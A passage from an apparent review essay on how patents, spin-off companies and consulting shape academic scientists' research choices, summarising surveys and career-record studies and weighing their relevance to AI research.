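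Researchers who give commerce little weight in choosing problems may still do commercial work. About half of the respondents to Walsh and colleagues had applied for a patent, negotiated over rights to an invention, prepared or founded a company, put a product or process on the market, or earned licence income. But on average they spent only about 3 percent of their time on commercial work. *What motivates academic scientists to engage in research commercialization* (Lam, 2010) draws on 36 interviews and a survey of 735 scientists at five British universities. It sorts their motives into "gold" (money), "ribbon" (reputation and career) and "puzzle" (the satisfaction of solving problems), and finds that gold played a fairly small part.

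Scientists who wanted to keep science and business apart mostly used commercial work to get resources for their research. Those with the most entrepreneurial values enjoyed the applied problems for their own sake and also wanted the money. For the first group, a personal share of royalties is probably a weak incentive, and a contract that pays for equipment and staff is probably a stronger one. Such a contract could affect which problems they choose, but in a survey its influence would appear under "access to funding", which 80 percent of the biomedical researchers rated as important.

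### Projects stopped by patents or by colleagues

Patents can also keep researchers from working on a problem if somebody else owns the rights to a method they need. Publication records reveal little about this because they include only projects that were carried out, while surveys can also cover those that researchers gave up or never began. Walsh and colleagues found almost no such effect. None of the academics in their random sample had stopped a project because of another party's patent in the previous two years, and only about 1 percent had been delayed by more than a month.

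The main reason seems to be that academics ignore patents. Only 5 percent regularly checked for patents that might cover their research, and a warning from their university made little difference. Of 381 respondents, 32 believed they had used patented knowledge. Of those, 24 asked the owner for permission and five carried on without asking. The result could therefore change if patent owners began to enforce their rights against academics.

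Colleagues who refused to share materials or data caused more trouble. HealthDay's *Selfish Science* reports that Eric Campbell, who co-wrote the 1996 survey, later led a study of data withholding at 100 American universities, in which 1,849 of 3,000 scientists replied. The Harvard Gazette's *Study examines data withholding in academic genetics* (2002) reports that 47 percent of the geneticists who had asked other academics for information, data or materials behind a published finding had been refused at least once in three years. The share of requests that failed was much lower, because the 47 percent includes anyone who had a single request refused. In the survey by Walsh and colleagues, 19 percent of academics had not received the material they last asked for. Failed requests between academics led researchers to abandon an average of 0.22 projects each over two years, or about one every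 nine years.

Academics in the Walsh survey mostly attributed their refusals to share material to the effort of supplying it and to scientific competition, and seldom to commercial interests. However, a statistical analysis of the same survey found that commercially active scientists were more likely to refuse, as were those who faced more competition or a greater burden of requests. Industry funding made no clear difference. Commercially active scientists may differ from their colleagues in other ways, so the analysis does not prove that commerce caused the refusals, but it gives reason to doubt the academics' explanations. Software and public datasets are easy to copy, so the effort of sharing should matter less in computing, and any commercial motive for refusing should be easier to see.

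### AI researchers and industry

Interviewers have asked AI researchers more about industry in general than about patents or royalties. The machine learning researchers interviewed for *Corporate Disruption in the Science of Machine Learning* (2016) disagreed about whether industry had changed academic research. One industry researcher thought that very few academic projects had changed course because of industry's interest, and that companies' work was perhaps just getting more press attention.

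For *A Study of Industry Influence in the Field of AI Research* (2025), Berman, Williams and Cohen interviewed 90 academics between May 2022 and March 2023. The interviewees belonged to six university AI networks in the United States, Britain and Australia, and included scholars in the humanities and social sciences as well as computer scientists. They said they used industry's interest to pursue their own research goals, and sometimes put what industry wanted ahead of those goals.

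Some interviewees had adjusted their research agendas to suit industry, and worried that promising directions in AI would suffer. Interviewees also described making their work seem closer to industry's interests than it was. One said that humanities researchers were rebranding themselves as AI ethics specialists because there was money for it. Researchers can relabel their work without changing the problem they study, so anyone who judges the direction of research by the wording of titles and grant applications may overestimate how far it has moved.

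The pressure came largely through universities and public funders. Both rewarded research with "impact", which in practice meant applied work with partners outside the university. Interviewees without secure posts expected to move between universities and companies during their careers. One academic in the humanities or social sciences said they would have become a more traditional humanities scholar if they had been free to follow their own interests, and called the path they took "a pragmatic choice". This is a rare direct statement of what a researcher would otherwise have done. However, the academic described the incentive of a fundable career and did not mention patents, shares or fees. The traditional career might also not have been available.

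Berman and colleagues also argue that academics have absorbed the commercial logic of technology companies. Interviewees described their goals as "scale" and "generalisability", meaning that many people in many settings would use their algorithms, models or datasets. They therefore worked abstractly enough to move between applications, much as a technology company builds one platform for many local markets. Such a researcher would prefer a general method for recognising objects in images to a system that identifies crop diseases in one district.

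The resemblance is real, but the interviews cannot show that companies caused it. Scientists valued general results long before there was a software industry, and a general method may be more fundamental than a local one. The argument would be stronger if researchers with few industry ties turned out to care less about scale. The study recruited people through AI networks, which the authors describe mainly as go-betweens for industry, government and universities, and partly through other participants' recommendations. It is therefore better evidence of how industry influences AI academics than of how many it influences. The interviews ended four months after the release of ChatGPT, and the industry has grown a great deal since.

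### Admitting influence and blaming it

People tend to report other people's faults more readily than their own. In the Walsh survey, academics who had asked for materials or data put the refusal rate at 18 percent, and those who had received such requests put it at 7 percent. *Data withholding and the next generation of scientists* found a similar pattern among doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers in the life sciences. Of those surveyed, 23 percent said somebody had refused them access to material behind published research, but only 8 percent said they had refused anyone. A few people who refuse often could explain part of the second gap, since it counts people and not requests.

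In *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022), a survey of researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language, 74 percent of respondents agreed that private companies had too much influence on the field. Among academics, 82 percent agreed, compared with 58 percent of people in industry. Academics may be more willing to see the influence because they can blame it on others, and industry researchers may be less willing because the criticism is aimed at their employers. The survey asked about the field as a whole, so a researcher could agree without believing that companies had affected their own choice of problem.

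Games researchers surveyed about their motives gave commerce very little weight. *Optimists at Heart* (Cook, 2022) reports a survey sent to 114 researchers who had published on AI in games at two 2021 conferences, of whom 27 replied. Asked to rate what motivated their work from 1 to 5, they gave personal interest the highest average, 4.7, and commercialisation the lowest, 1.93. Respondents under 30 gave commercialisation 1.5. Cook warns that the sample is too small to be more than anecdotal, and that researchers may not like to admit to financial motives. However, nobody mentioned commercialisation when the questionnaire opened by asking why they had written a recent paper, before it suggested any reasons. Five did mention getting their work to industry, which can bring prestige without any income.

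Researchers give a different impression in their published papers. Cook read the AI papers from the 2021 IEEE Conference on Games and found that many justified the research by savings for game developers or by the size of the games market, while none mentioned personal interest. Of 17 British grants for research on AI in games, 80 percent included a promise to strengthen the national economy. Researchers may therefore play down money in a survey about motives but play up commercial value to reviewers and funders. Cook admits to having played up commercial value as a doctoral student, in a first paper on software that designs games. Cook claimed without evidence that such software would reduce developers' workload, because that seemed a safe reason for a newcomer to give. The real reason was curiosity about whether a computer could design a game at all.

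## Career records of researchers who patent and license

Career records show what researchers published before and after they took out a patent, without relying on what they say about their motives in surveys. Azoulay and colleagues assembled the most useful records for studying the choice of problems. They drew 12,000 people at random from a register of doctoral dissertations, in the same mix of fields as the scientific advisers of biotechnology companies. They dropped anyone who had never published, had published only from companies or had left academia early. This left 3,862 life scientists at American universities and public research institutions, with records running from 1967 to 1999. Of these, 717 (18.6 percent) had a patent, and most of those had only one or two.

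### Scoring papers by their titles

The study tested whether a scientist's topics moved closer to those on which other scientists take out patents. It judged her topics by the words in the titles of her papers, giving more weight to words that patenting scientists used much more than others did. To calculate a word's weight, the study took its share of all the title words each patenting scientist had used, added up these shares, and divided the total by the number of times scientists without patents had used the word.

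One of the paper's examples is "endoplasmic reticulum", a structure inside cells, which the paper counts as a single word. Carlos Hirschberg of Boston University, who had a patent, used it five times among 445 title words, a share of 0.011. The shares of all 22 patenting scientists who used the word add up to 0.114, and scientists without patents used it 46 times. Dividing 0.114 by 46 gives about 0.0025, which the paper multiplies by 100 and lists as 0.247.

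A scientist's patentability score for a year is the average weight of the title words she used in that year. Suppose a heart and muscle researcher uses ten title words a year, each of them "tropomyosin" (a muscle protein), "enzyme" or "atherosclerosis". The table uses rounded weights from the paper.

| Title word | Weight | Uses in year 1 | Uses in year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tropomyosin | 0.02 | 6 | 5 |
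| Enzyme | 0.10 | 3 | 3 |
| Atherosclerosis | 0.29 | 1 | 2 |
| **Score** | | **0.071** | **0.098** |

In year 1 the score is (6 × 0.02 + 3 × 0.10 + 1 × 0.29) ÷ 10, or 0.071. Replacing one "tropomyosin" with "atherosclerosis" raises it by 38 percent.

The weights come from the previous year and leave out the scientist's own papers, so she can't raise her score by patenting her existing topic. But her score can rise without any change in her work if other people who study the same things begin to patent. She can also change her wording without changing her problem, as some AI academics told Berman and colleagues they had done to appeal to industry. The score measures only the direction of her research, not how fundamental it is. A title about atherosclerosis could belong to a routine drug test or a fundamental discovery.

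### What changed after the first patent

The table gives the working paper's estimates, next to the average for the whole sample.

| Measure | Sample average | Change after a first patent |
|---|---|---|
| Patentability score | 0.084 | up 5.3 percent |
| Share of papers with a company co-author | 7.5 percent | up 36 percent |
| Share of company authors in the journals used | 7.6 percent | up 4.2 percent |
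| Papers per year | 1.7 | up 14 to 29 percent |
| Impact factor of the journals used | 4.0 | no clear change |

The range for papers per year comes from two methods. Comparing each scientist's output before and after the patent gives an increase of 14 percent, which is probably too low because scientists tend to patent after an unusually good year. The 29 percent estimate uses inverse probability weighting, which can't adjust for talent that the records don't capture, so it is probably too high. Without the weights, the gap between scientists who had patented and those who had not was 52 percent, so much of that gap was due to selection. For a scientist with average output, an increase of 14 to 29 percent is between a quarter and a half of an extra paper a year.

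The earlier version measured quality by the journals' impact factors, which reflect how often other papers cite a journal's articles, and by how often the scientist was first or last author, the positions that carry most credit in biology. Neither measure changed clearly with patenting. The published version, *The Impact of Academic Patenting on the Rate, Quality and Direction* (Azoulay, Ding and Stuart, 2009), reports a weak positive effect on quality. Economic theory predicts that commercial rewards lead researchers to riskier projects, which would widen the spread in quality. Both versions use averages, so neither can test this prediction.

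The authors call the common worry about patenting "misplaced" because they take it to be about output. If patenting took scientists away from public research, those who patented should have published fewer or worse papers, and they did not. In the working paper, the authors reject the worry only "in its simplest form", a qualification missing from the published abstract. In both versions, they say that patenters may be moving towards questions of commercial interest. In the working paper, they leave open whether that is harmful, since patentable work may also be scientifically deep, as Stokes argued.

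The average shift of 5.3 percent is very small, about a twentieth of the standard deviation in scores. The heart and muscle researcher in the example would raise her score by that much if she replaced one "tropomyosin" with "atherosclerosis" in about every 70 title words. Hirschberg averaged about 15 title words per paper, so that would be one word in nearly five papers. But the paper does not show how the shift was spread among patenters, and the same average would result if a tenth of them raised their scores by half and the rest did not change theirs.

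The share of papers with company co-authors rose from about 7.5 percent to about 10 percent, a much larger proportional increase, but from a low base. Co-authorship is less direct evidence of a new direction than the titles are, because a scientist can work with a company on the problem she was already studying. The shift toward journals with more company authors was tiny, from 7.6 to about 7.9 percent.

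Patenters also published more, so their output without company co-authors need not have shrunk. Suppose a group of scientists would have published 100 papers if they had not patented, including 92 or 93 with no company co-author. With 14 to 29 percent more papers and a slightly larger share co-authored with companies, they would publish between 102 and 116 with no company co-author. This fits the simulated careers of Thursby and colleagues, in which basic and applied research often both grew even as the applied share rose.

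The estimates for direction are less secure than those for output. For output, the authors compared each scientist with herself over time as well as with others, and calculated how large a hidden difference between patenters and non-patenters would have to be to explain away the effect. They did neither for the three measures of direction. If the patenters had always been more interested in industry in ways the records missed, some or all of the 5.3 percent could be due to selection.

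The measures also do not capture changes in research problems after a scientist leaves academia, because the data exclude papers written after that point. Scientists who applied for a patent were 36 percent more likely to leave in the following year. The analysis adjusts its weights for these departures, but someone who joins a company to develop an invention may change problems far more than anyone who stays.

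### The burst of papers before the patent

*The Determinants of Faculty Patenting Behavior* (Azoulay, Ding and Stuart, 2005), an earlier paper on the same scientists, looked more closely at the burst of publications that tends to come before a patent. In the later estimates, a scientist who published about 2.4 more papers than usual in one year was 13 percent more likely to apply for a first patent in the next. Her number of papers from earlier years made no clear difference. A patentability score in the top quarter raised the chance by 22 percent, and again only the latest year's score mattered.

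This pattern counts against two common explanations of academic patenting. The papers of a scientist's whole career did not predict patenting better than those of one year, as they should have if scientists patented mainly to make money from an established reputation. Output also did not fall while scientists prepared their applications, as it should have if a patent took much time away from research. The paper considers it more likely that a scientist finds a productive new line of work, which yields several papers and something to patent. Whether the papers or the patent application came first may mean little, since US law lets an inventor file up to a year after publishing, although Stanford's licensing office won't use that year.

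On this account the discovery leads to the patent, and the hope of a patent need not have influenced the choice of problem. Some of the shift in topics after the patent may then be the same line of work continuing. But the data would look much the same if a scientist had moved into the new area because she expected the results to be patentable, since her score would still rise before the patent.

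The weighting removes any such early move because it treats it as a difference between people that existed before the patent. The 5.3 percent therefore estimates what happens after a scientist patents, perhaps because she meets people in industry or comes to think of herself as an inventor. It excludes any effect the prospect of a patent had on her earlier choices. It also compares her with colleagues who could have patented too, some of whom may have chosen topics in the hope of a patent they never got. For both reasons, the effect of the commercial incentive on the direction of research could be larger than 5.3 percent.

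Opportunity explains only part of why scientists patent. Azoulay and colleagues found that scientists were more likely to patent if their co-authors had done so or if their university owned many patents. Colleagues may make patenting seem easier or more respectable, or commercially minded scientists may seek each other out. Azoulay and colleagues also mention that patenting could harm basic research despite the burst of papers, because a patentable line of work might stop producing new findings sooner than a purely scientific one. A productive few years now would then mean less fundamental knowledge later.

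### Engineers and repeat patentees

Agrawal and Henderson (2001), in *Putting Patents in Context*, studied the departments of mechanical and electrical engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They found that researchers with more patents did not publish more or fewer papers, but their papers were cited more. Most of the faculty never patented, and most estimated that patents carried less than 10 percent of the knowledge that left their laboratories. In interviews, they said they decided whether to patent after doing the research, not when choosing the project. That agrees with the view that the discovery comes first, though it relies on researchers' accounts of their own motives.

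*Commercializing the laboratory* (Fabrizio and Di Minin, 2008) covered more fields. It paired 150 academic inventors, drawn from a random sample of university patents, with colleagues in the same department who had finished their doctorates at about the same time and had no patents. After a first patent, researchers published about 20 percent more papers a year, close to the middle of the range for life scientists. Only university-owned patents were associated with more papers. Company-owned patents showed no clear link in either direction, but there were too few for a precise estimate.

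Average citations per paper did not change after a researcher's first patent but fell as she accumulated more. Each additional patent was associated with about 2 percent fewer citations per paper, so a researcher with ten patents would have about a fifth fewer than if she had none. The MIT study found that patents and citations rose together, and Fabrizio and Di Minin found the same when they repeated its calculation with their own data. The link turned negative once they compared researchers who were publishing the same number of papers that year. Researchers' most productive years also tend to bring more citations per paper, so without that adjustment the effect of a productive year can be mistaken for an effect of patenting.

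Adjusting for the number of papers, however, hides part of the benefit of patenting if patenting brings money or contacts that help a researcher publish more. Without the adjustment, repeat patentees showed no clear fall in citations. The result is therefore best read as a comparison between equally productive researchers, in which those with many patents write papers that are cited less.

Citations could fall even if the research has not become weaker or more applied, because other scientists may avoid building on patented work for fear of legal trouble. Rosell and Agrawal (2006), in *University Patenting*, cite a study by Fiona Murray and Scott Stern in which citations to papers with a matching patent fell by 9 to 17 percent after the patent office granted it.

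The effect of patenting may also depend on how many patents a researcher has. Someone can patent a result of ordinary research with little effect on what she does next, but to produce patents steadily she may have to choose problems that lead to them. This would explain why the life scientists, most of whom had one or two patents, showed no loss of quality. The inventors in the Fabrizio and Di Minin sample averaged more than ten patents each, and five had at least 50. An average taken mostly over occasional patentees is weak evidence about researchers who patent this often.

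Rosell and Agrawal found a sign that some researchers plan for patents. In the early 1980s, university inventions built on earlier patents from a wider range of owners than company inventions did. By the early 1990s, that difference had shrunk by more than half, mostly because of changes at universities with long experience of patenting. An invention that depends on many other owners' patents is harder to sell because the buyer has to negotiate with all of them. Rosell and Agrawal suggest that researchers may have begun to choose approaches that avoid this problem. If so, commerce was influencing how researchers tackled a problem as well as which problem they chose. But university lawyers may have become more careful about which earlier patents they cited, and the study covers only research that led to a patent.

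### The share of research that is basic

*University Licensing* (Thursby and Thursby, 2010) examines whether patenting draws researchers away from basic work, which titles and citations do not show directly. It uses the records of 4,988 scientists and engineers at 11 major American universities between 1983 and 1999. It tracks who reported an invention to the technology transfer office, because such a report shows that the researcher saw commercial potential, whether or not a patent followed. Nearly 64 percent never reported an invention, and only 2 percent did so in eight or more of those years.

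The study counted a paper as basic research if it appeared in a journal that applied journals often cite but that seldom cites them. Researchers published more basic papers around the time they reported an invention than at other times, but basic papers made up a smaller fraction of their work than of the work of colleagues who never reported one. Their basic and applied research both seem to have grown, with applied research growing more.

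The averages combine fields with different patterns. Among biologists, about 70 percent of papers were basic whether or not the researchers reported inventions. Among engineers and physical scientists, the fraction was similar for those who never reported an invention and lower for those who did. These inventors' fraction was mostly about as low in years when they reported no inventions as in years when they did. If inventing had temporarily drawn them away from basic work, the fraction should have recovered in the years between inventions. It looks more as if the inventors were researchers who already did more applied work, although a lasting shift toward applied work after the first invention would produce a similar pattern.

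Thursby and Thursby (2011), in *Has the Bayh-Dole act compromised basic research?*, used data from eight universities to test whether the chance to profit had changed nothing, diverted researchers from basic work, or increased both basic and applied work. They found no support for diversion and the most support for an increase in both. However, the data cannot fully answer the title's question because the records start three years after the Act passed. They show how inventors differed from other researchers under the new rules, but not what the same people would have done under the old ones.

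The journal rating is also crude. The 2010 paper describes Susan Lindquist, a molecular biologist who studied how proteins fold. After her first patent application in 1994, her output doubled from five papers a year to ten by 2001, and all but one of her papers appeared in journals with the most basic rating. One of these was about Parkinson's and Huntington's diseases, and Thursby and Thursby call it applied. They also concede that no study of this kind could detect a move from research driven by curiosity alone to basic research with a use in view, which may be how a good scientist is most likely to respond to a commercial incentive.

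In all of these studies, researchers who patent publish at least as much as those who don't, and in most they publish more. The evidence of harm is inconsistent and comes from people who patent or report inventions often. In the Thursby data, researchers with many past inventions received less federal funding than otherwise similar colleagues, but their papers did not attract fewer citations. The fall in citations that Fabrizio and Di Minin found may therefore depend on their sample or their adjustment. That fall is still a better reason for concern than anything in the records of people who patent occasionally.

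### How far this applies to computing

These samples include some computer scientists, mixed with engineers. According to Rosell and Agrawal, the MIT study included computer science faculty. Computer scientists and electrical engineers together made up 11 percent of the Fabrizio and Di Minin sample, or about 16 inventors, too few to analyse separately. Thursby and Thursby also cite a study of Stanford electrical engineers by Brent Goldfarb, Gerald Marschke and Amy Smith, in which those who reported inventions published more papers, of similar or better quality. These findings suggest that patenting does not reduce output in fields close to computing, but they provide little evidence of how computer scientists choose problems.

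Patents are probably a poorer guide to commercial activity in computing than in biology, because a new drug is hard to sell without one and software is not. A computer scientist who has never patented may have stronger commercial interests than one who has. A study that compared patenters with non-patenters could therefore have commercially active people in both groups, which would make any effect of commerce on their choice of problems harder to see.

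The usual measures of research would also need changing. Computer scientists publish much of their best work at conferences, so journal impact factors and ratings of basic journals would omit or misrepresent it. Title words would work for conference papers, but AI's vocabulary changes quickly. In the patentability score, a word has no weight until a scientist with a patent has used it in a title. The score would therefore lag behind new commercial topics, and researchers who moved into one early could appear to be moving away from the market.

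An AI method may be out of date before its patent is granted, and a competing group may publish first while the researcher waits to file. A patent is then worth less to an AI researcher than to a biologist with a promising drug, and she is less likely to choose a problem in the hope of patenting the result. She may gain more from founding or advising a company while the method is still new, but any effect of that on her research would not appear in patent records.

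## Career records of researchers who found companies or consult

Records of founders include some commercially active researchers whom patent records miss. Founding a company also takes far more of a researcher's time than patenting does, because she has to find customers, staff and investors, and it ties her wealth to one product. If commercial incentives change which problems researchers choose, the change should be easiest to see among founders.

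### Founders at Imperial College London

In *Attention to Exploration*, Fini, Perkmann and Ross (2022) followed the research staff of Imperial College London, from junior researchers to professors, between 2001 and 2012. They matched the university's records with the British register of companies. A researcher counted as a founder if she was a director of a new company from the start and had significant control over it, for example by holding more than a quarter of the shares. Of 9,502 academics, 221 founded a company. The analysis of research topics covers 6,653 people in engineering, natural sciences, medicine and business, including 143 founders.

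Fini and colleagues disagree with critics of skewing, who assume that scientists without commercial interests choose problems on their merits. They argue that reviewers and grant panels favour the standard questions of their own discipline, so answering those is the safest way to build a reputation, and moving to another field is risky. Founding a company draws a scientist's attention away from her discipline. She has to solve problems from other fields to make the product work, and she meets industrial scientists and investors who don't care which field a problem comes from. One historical example is long-distance telephony, which led to new research on noise and signalling.

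The study counted a researcher as exploring in a given year if she published at least one article in a journal category in which she had never published before. A mechanical engineer's first article in a materials science journal would count, but her second would not. The main analysis excluded journals classed as multidisciplinary.

Founders had 29 percent higher odds of exploring, or entering a new category, than comparable colleagues who had not founded a company. Senior faculty who never founded a company explored in about 32 percent of years. Their odds, the chance of exploring divided by the chance of not exploring, were 0.32 ÷ 0.68, or 0.47. Increasing those odds by 29 percent gives 0.61, or a 38 percent chance, so a senior founder would explore in about one extra year out of every 17.

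The increase was largest among researchers who had rarely written papers with colleagues in other Imperial departments. For those with ten or more such co-authorships in the previous five years, founding a company made no clear difference, probably because they were already encountering problems from outside their discipline.

Ten interviews illustrate how a company's commercial work can lead researchers to scientific questions they had not planned to ask. A professor of medicine developed a technique whose obvious use was in vaccines, a subject he had known nothing about. Applying it led him to a new mechanism of disease, which became the basis of most of his later research. Another medical researcher was testing peptides as drugs when he or she noticed that they had unexpected effects on cells, which then became a way to study the cells: "We were using our applied research to do fundamental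 research." The interviews do not show how often this happens.

Journal categories are a coarse guide to the choice of problems. An engineer who publishes her usual method in a medical journal, because hospitals are her customers, counts as exploring even though she has not taken up a new scientific problem. People who publish more are also more likely to count as exploring. If each paper has a 10 percent chance of appearing in a new category, someone with two papers in a year has a 19 percent chance of exploring, and someone with three has a 27 percent chance. The third paper raises the odds by 58 percent without any change in the researcher's willingness to explore. The estimate does not hold the number of papers in that year constant. However, founding a company did not clearly raise the number of papers weighted by the journals' impact factors, so extra papers are unlikely to explain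 the whole difference.

Founders also published more in applied journals, and according to the study, founding the company caused at least part of this change. They therefore became more ambitious if ambition means exploring new areas, but less ambitious if it means doing basic research. A board-game researcher who accepts a commission for a racing game makes a similar move, into a new area but towards applications. The founders' records support the hope that commercial work leads scientists to new problems, as well as the fear that it makes their research more applied.

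### What explains the founders' citations

Fini and colleagues also estimate that the papers a founder published in one year received 73 more citations over the next three years than those of a comparable colleague. Exploration accounted for only about five of those citations, or 6.5 percent of the effect. They had expected it to be the reason for the increase, since a scientist who brings ideas from one field into another may solve problems that specialists could not.

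The authors suggest that a finer measure of exploration might explain more of the founders' citation advantage. They also tested other explanations, including larger grants, more industry contracts and more applied work, but the advantage remained after they adjusted for each. Most of it is therefore unexplained, and one possibility is that the founders were better scientists in ways that the university's records did not capture. The advantage also depended on the citation cutoff. Founders were clearly more likely to write a paper among the most cited 3 percent at Imperial, but not among the top 1, 5 or 10 percent.

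To deal with selection, the study used inverse probability weighting, as Azoulay and colleagues had done for patents. The weights hardly changed the result for exploration, with founders' odds 28.8 percent higher without them and 29.6 percent higher with them. This might mean that selection matters little, or it could mean that the records are a poor guide to who will found a company. Senior faculty, clinicians and inventors were more likely to found one, but the recorded traits together explained only a small part of the variation. A restless temperament or an early interest in applications, for example, would not appear in the records.

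Founders' odds of exploring were about 72 percent higher than non-founders' before Fini and colleagues adjusted for career stage, past exploration and the share of co-authors from outside Imperial. These adjustments removed much of the gap, so differences that weren't recorded could explain more of it. The adjustments may also have hidden part of the effect of founding a company, since doing so may raise a researcher's share of outside co-authors.

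The order of events is also uncertain. A scientist may start work in a new field, find something worth selling and register a company while her first papers in the field are still under review. Those papers would count as exploration after founding, although she entered the field before she founded the company. The burst of papers before a patent raises the same problem.

### Elite directors and scientists who leave

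Buenstorf (2009) reached less favourable conclusions in *Is commercialization good or bad for science?*, which followed directors of institutes in the Max Planck Society, a German research organisation, from 1985 to 2004. Inventing did not reduce their publications or citations. According to Fini and colleagues' summary, licensing an invention to their own company improved the directors' research performance, but involvement in a company harmed it.

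An earlier version, *Is Academic Entrepreneurship Good or Bad for Science?*, tested two common explanations of why commerce might help research. It found little evidence that inventors learned from dealing with firms, and licence income did not let them do more research. The first finding is hard to reconcile with the Imperial interviews, in which founders said they learned a great deal from commercial work.

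When Fini and colleagues applied Buenstorf's method to Imperial's senior faculty, they found a positive effect on citations. They think their results differ from Buenstorf's more because of the people studied than because of the methods. Buenstorf's Max Planck sample included 11 Nobel laureates, and its founders published almost nine papers a year, compared with six for senior faculty at Imperial. A Max Planck director who already has generous funding and a wide choice of problems may gain less from a company's contacts and money, while losing just as much time to it.

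All the Imperial founders in the main analysis were still on the university's staff and had reason to keep publishing. Toole and Czarnitzki (2010), in *Commercializing Science*, studied life scientists who started or joined companies and spent most of their working time there. They identified these scientists through the Small Business Innovation Research programme, which awards American government grants to small firms. The leader of a funded project must spend at least 51 percent of her time at the firm.

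The working paper *Life Scientist Mobility from Academe to Industry* (2007) compares 89 scientists who moved from academia to industry with 444 colleagues. Both groups had received grants from the National Institutes of Health. Before moving, the 89 published 25.9 percent more papers a year than their colleagues. Afterwards they published 16.7 percent fewer than they had before, which by these figures was still about 5 percent more than their colleagues.

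That average combines people with different career paths. About a third left academia temporarily and a third permanently, and the authors could not trace the rest. According to ZEW, the Mannheim economic research institute that published the working paper, Czarnitzki and Toole separated these groups in a 2009 follow-up study. No group returned to its earlier output, but scientists who came back, or who had left only partly, published as much as colleagues who never commercialised. Those who left for good or whose later careers were unknown published less.

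Toole and Czarnitzki also estimated how many papers American universities as a whole lost because of such moves. Their figure for 1994 to 2004 equals 86 percent of the papers MIT published in those years. They call the estimate speculative, and it depends on strong assumptions. It treats every university spin-off as if one scientist had left permanently with about 18 years left in her career, although many founders keep their university posts. It also assumes that founders in all fields outperform their colleagues by as much as these life scientists did.

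For the direction of research, the more important consequence of leaving is that somebody else may choose the problems, as in the model of Aghion and colleagues. Publication counts cannot show whether this happens, because a scientist who works on a bold problem in secret and one who has stopped doing research both publish nothing. AI researchers who hold both university and company posts may continue to publish, which would make any change in their topics easier to follow.

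Engineers are closer to computing than life scientists are, and the evidence on their output is more favourable. Toole and Czarnitzki cite a 2007 study by Lowe and Gonzalez-Brambila of 150 founders in science and engineering. The engineers published more than their former fellow graduate students and more than their co-authors at the same university. Founders in biomedicine published more than their former fellow students but less than their co-authors.

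### The founder's doctoral students

A professor's company can also affect students who have no stake in it. Maria Roche's *Academic Entrepreneurship* (2023) uses records from an elite American research university to follow professors and their doctoral students in computer science, engineering and the life sciences from 2001 to 2017. Students whose professors were running companies published less during and after their doctorates. They were less likely to become professors and more likely to join consulting firms.

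The *Supplementary Appendix for Academic Entrepreneurship* reports that students of professors who founded a company at any time published an average of 6.5 papers during the doctorate, compared with 5.5 for all students. Founders were unusually productive professors, and their students published more as a result, so a simple comparison would have missed the effect of a professor's involvement in a company. Roche therefore compared students of the same professor, some of whom had worked in the laboratory while the professor was involved in a company and some of whom had not. The table gives approximate differences, calculated from her estimates for 2,536 students and 434 professors.

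| Years of the doctorate that overlapped with the professor's company | Papers | Highly cited papers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 14 percent fewer | 14 percent fewer |
| 3 or 4 | 26 percent fewer | 37 percent fewer |
| 5 or more | 39 percent fewer | 45 percent fewer |

Of the three rows, only the first has differences small enough to be due to chance. The steady increase suggests that the company was responsible, since students who spent longer in the laboratory with a distracted professor would lose more supervision. But students who make slow progress also stay longer, which may explain some of the difference in the last row.

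Two other explanations receive little support. The students who overlapped with a company arrived with slightly higher test scores than the others, which is evidence against founders having attracted weaker students. Roche also found no clear increase in their patenting, though they should have patented more if founders had moved them onto commercial problems that produce patents instead of papers. She concludes that poorer training is a more likely cause than a change in the students' research orientation.

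If she is right, the company did not skew the students' topics, but it could still affect the direction of research, because professors choose problems for whole laboratories and fewer of these students became professors. Studies of the founders' own topics would miss this effect. About a tenth of the students in the sample were in computer science and about a fifth were in electrical and computer engineering, so this evidence is closer to AI than most. But it comes from one university, and the published estimates do not separate computer science from the other fields.

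The professors' own records also differ from those at Imperial. Four years after founding a company, they published about 25 percent fewer papers than in the year they founded it, and after five years about 29 percent fewer. Their highly cited papers fell by 19 percent after four years and 27 percent after five. When Roche used the period six or more years before founding as the baseline, the fall in all papers was smaller and less certain, but this was not true of highly cited papers. The decline appeared only after several years, so a shorter study could miss it.

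The financial reward is not assured either. According to the notes for Beyond the Breakthrough, a podcast on university spin-offs, Roche examined hundreds of biotechnology spin-offs and found that they were much less likely to raise significant funding if they had a professor as a founder or if their technology was closely linked to the original laboratory's research. If software companies follow the same pattern, professors would have less financial reason to steer their academic research towards their company's product.

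### Three types of consulting

Consulting is far more common than founding a company. *What's the Price of Academic Consulting?* (Fudickar, Hottenrott and Lawson, 2018) cites a 2015 survey of more than 18,000 British academics. In the previous three years, 44 percent of engineers had consulted, compared with 25 percent of academics in the natural sciences or humanities. By 2017, British universities' income from consulting had grown by half in ten years and made up a tenth of their external income. Those figures leave out work that academics arrange privately.

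Perkmann and Walsh (2008), in *Engaging the scholar*, divide academic consulting into three types by what drives it. A computer scientist who works on image recognition could do all three. In opportunity-driven consulting, she meets a demand for expertise she already has, for example by giving evidence in a patent dispute for a fee. In commercialisation-driven consulting, she helps a company develop her own invention, for example by advising a camera maker that has licensed her method. Her consulting is research-driven if she advises a hospital mainly to see the scans on which existing methods fail.

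They expect consulting in general to do little to push academic research towards applied topics. That is plausible for opportunity-driven consulting, because the client pays for knowledge the researcher already has. The work takes her time but gives her little reason to change her research, unless she starts choosing topics that make her expertise easier to sell. Commercialisation-driven consulting comes after she has chosen a problem and solved it. Its most likely effect is to keep her on the same line of work for longer, which would reduce exploration.

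Research-driven consulting is the most likely to change her problems, since she takes it on to find new ones. Perkmann and Walsh also expect it to go with higher research productivity. If both expectations are correct, the consulting that most increases a researcher's output also changes its direction the most. A study could then find no loss of papers even among people whose topics had changed a great deal. Whether the new topics were more or less ambitious would depend on the client. The hospital's difficult scans, for example, might reveal a general weakness in image recognition, or they might need only a routine adjustment.

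D'Este and Perkmann surveyed British researchers in the physical and engineering sciences and found that most worked with industry to further their research. Only commercial motives explained patenting and founding companies, while research motives strongly influenced consulting. This supports treating consulting separately from the other two, though researchers may prefer to give a scientific reason for work that also pays them.

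### Consultants who stop publishing

Fudickar and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence on what happens to consultants' research. They linked a 2008 survey of how academics in Germany divided a typical working week to publication records up to 2013. The sample covered 951 academics at universities and public research institutes in engineering, the natural and life sciences, the social sciences and the humanities. Of these academics, 44 percent consulted, with 17 percent of the sample advising only public bodies, 13 percent only private companies and 14 percent both.

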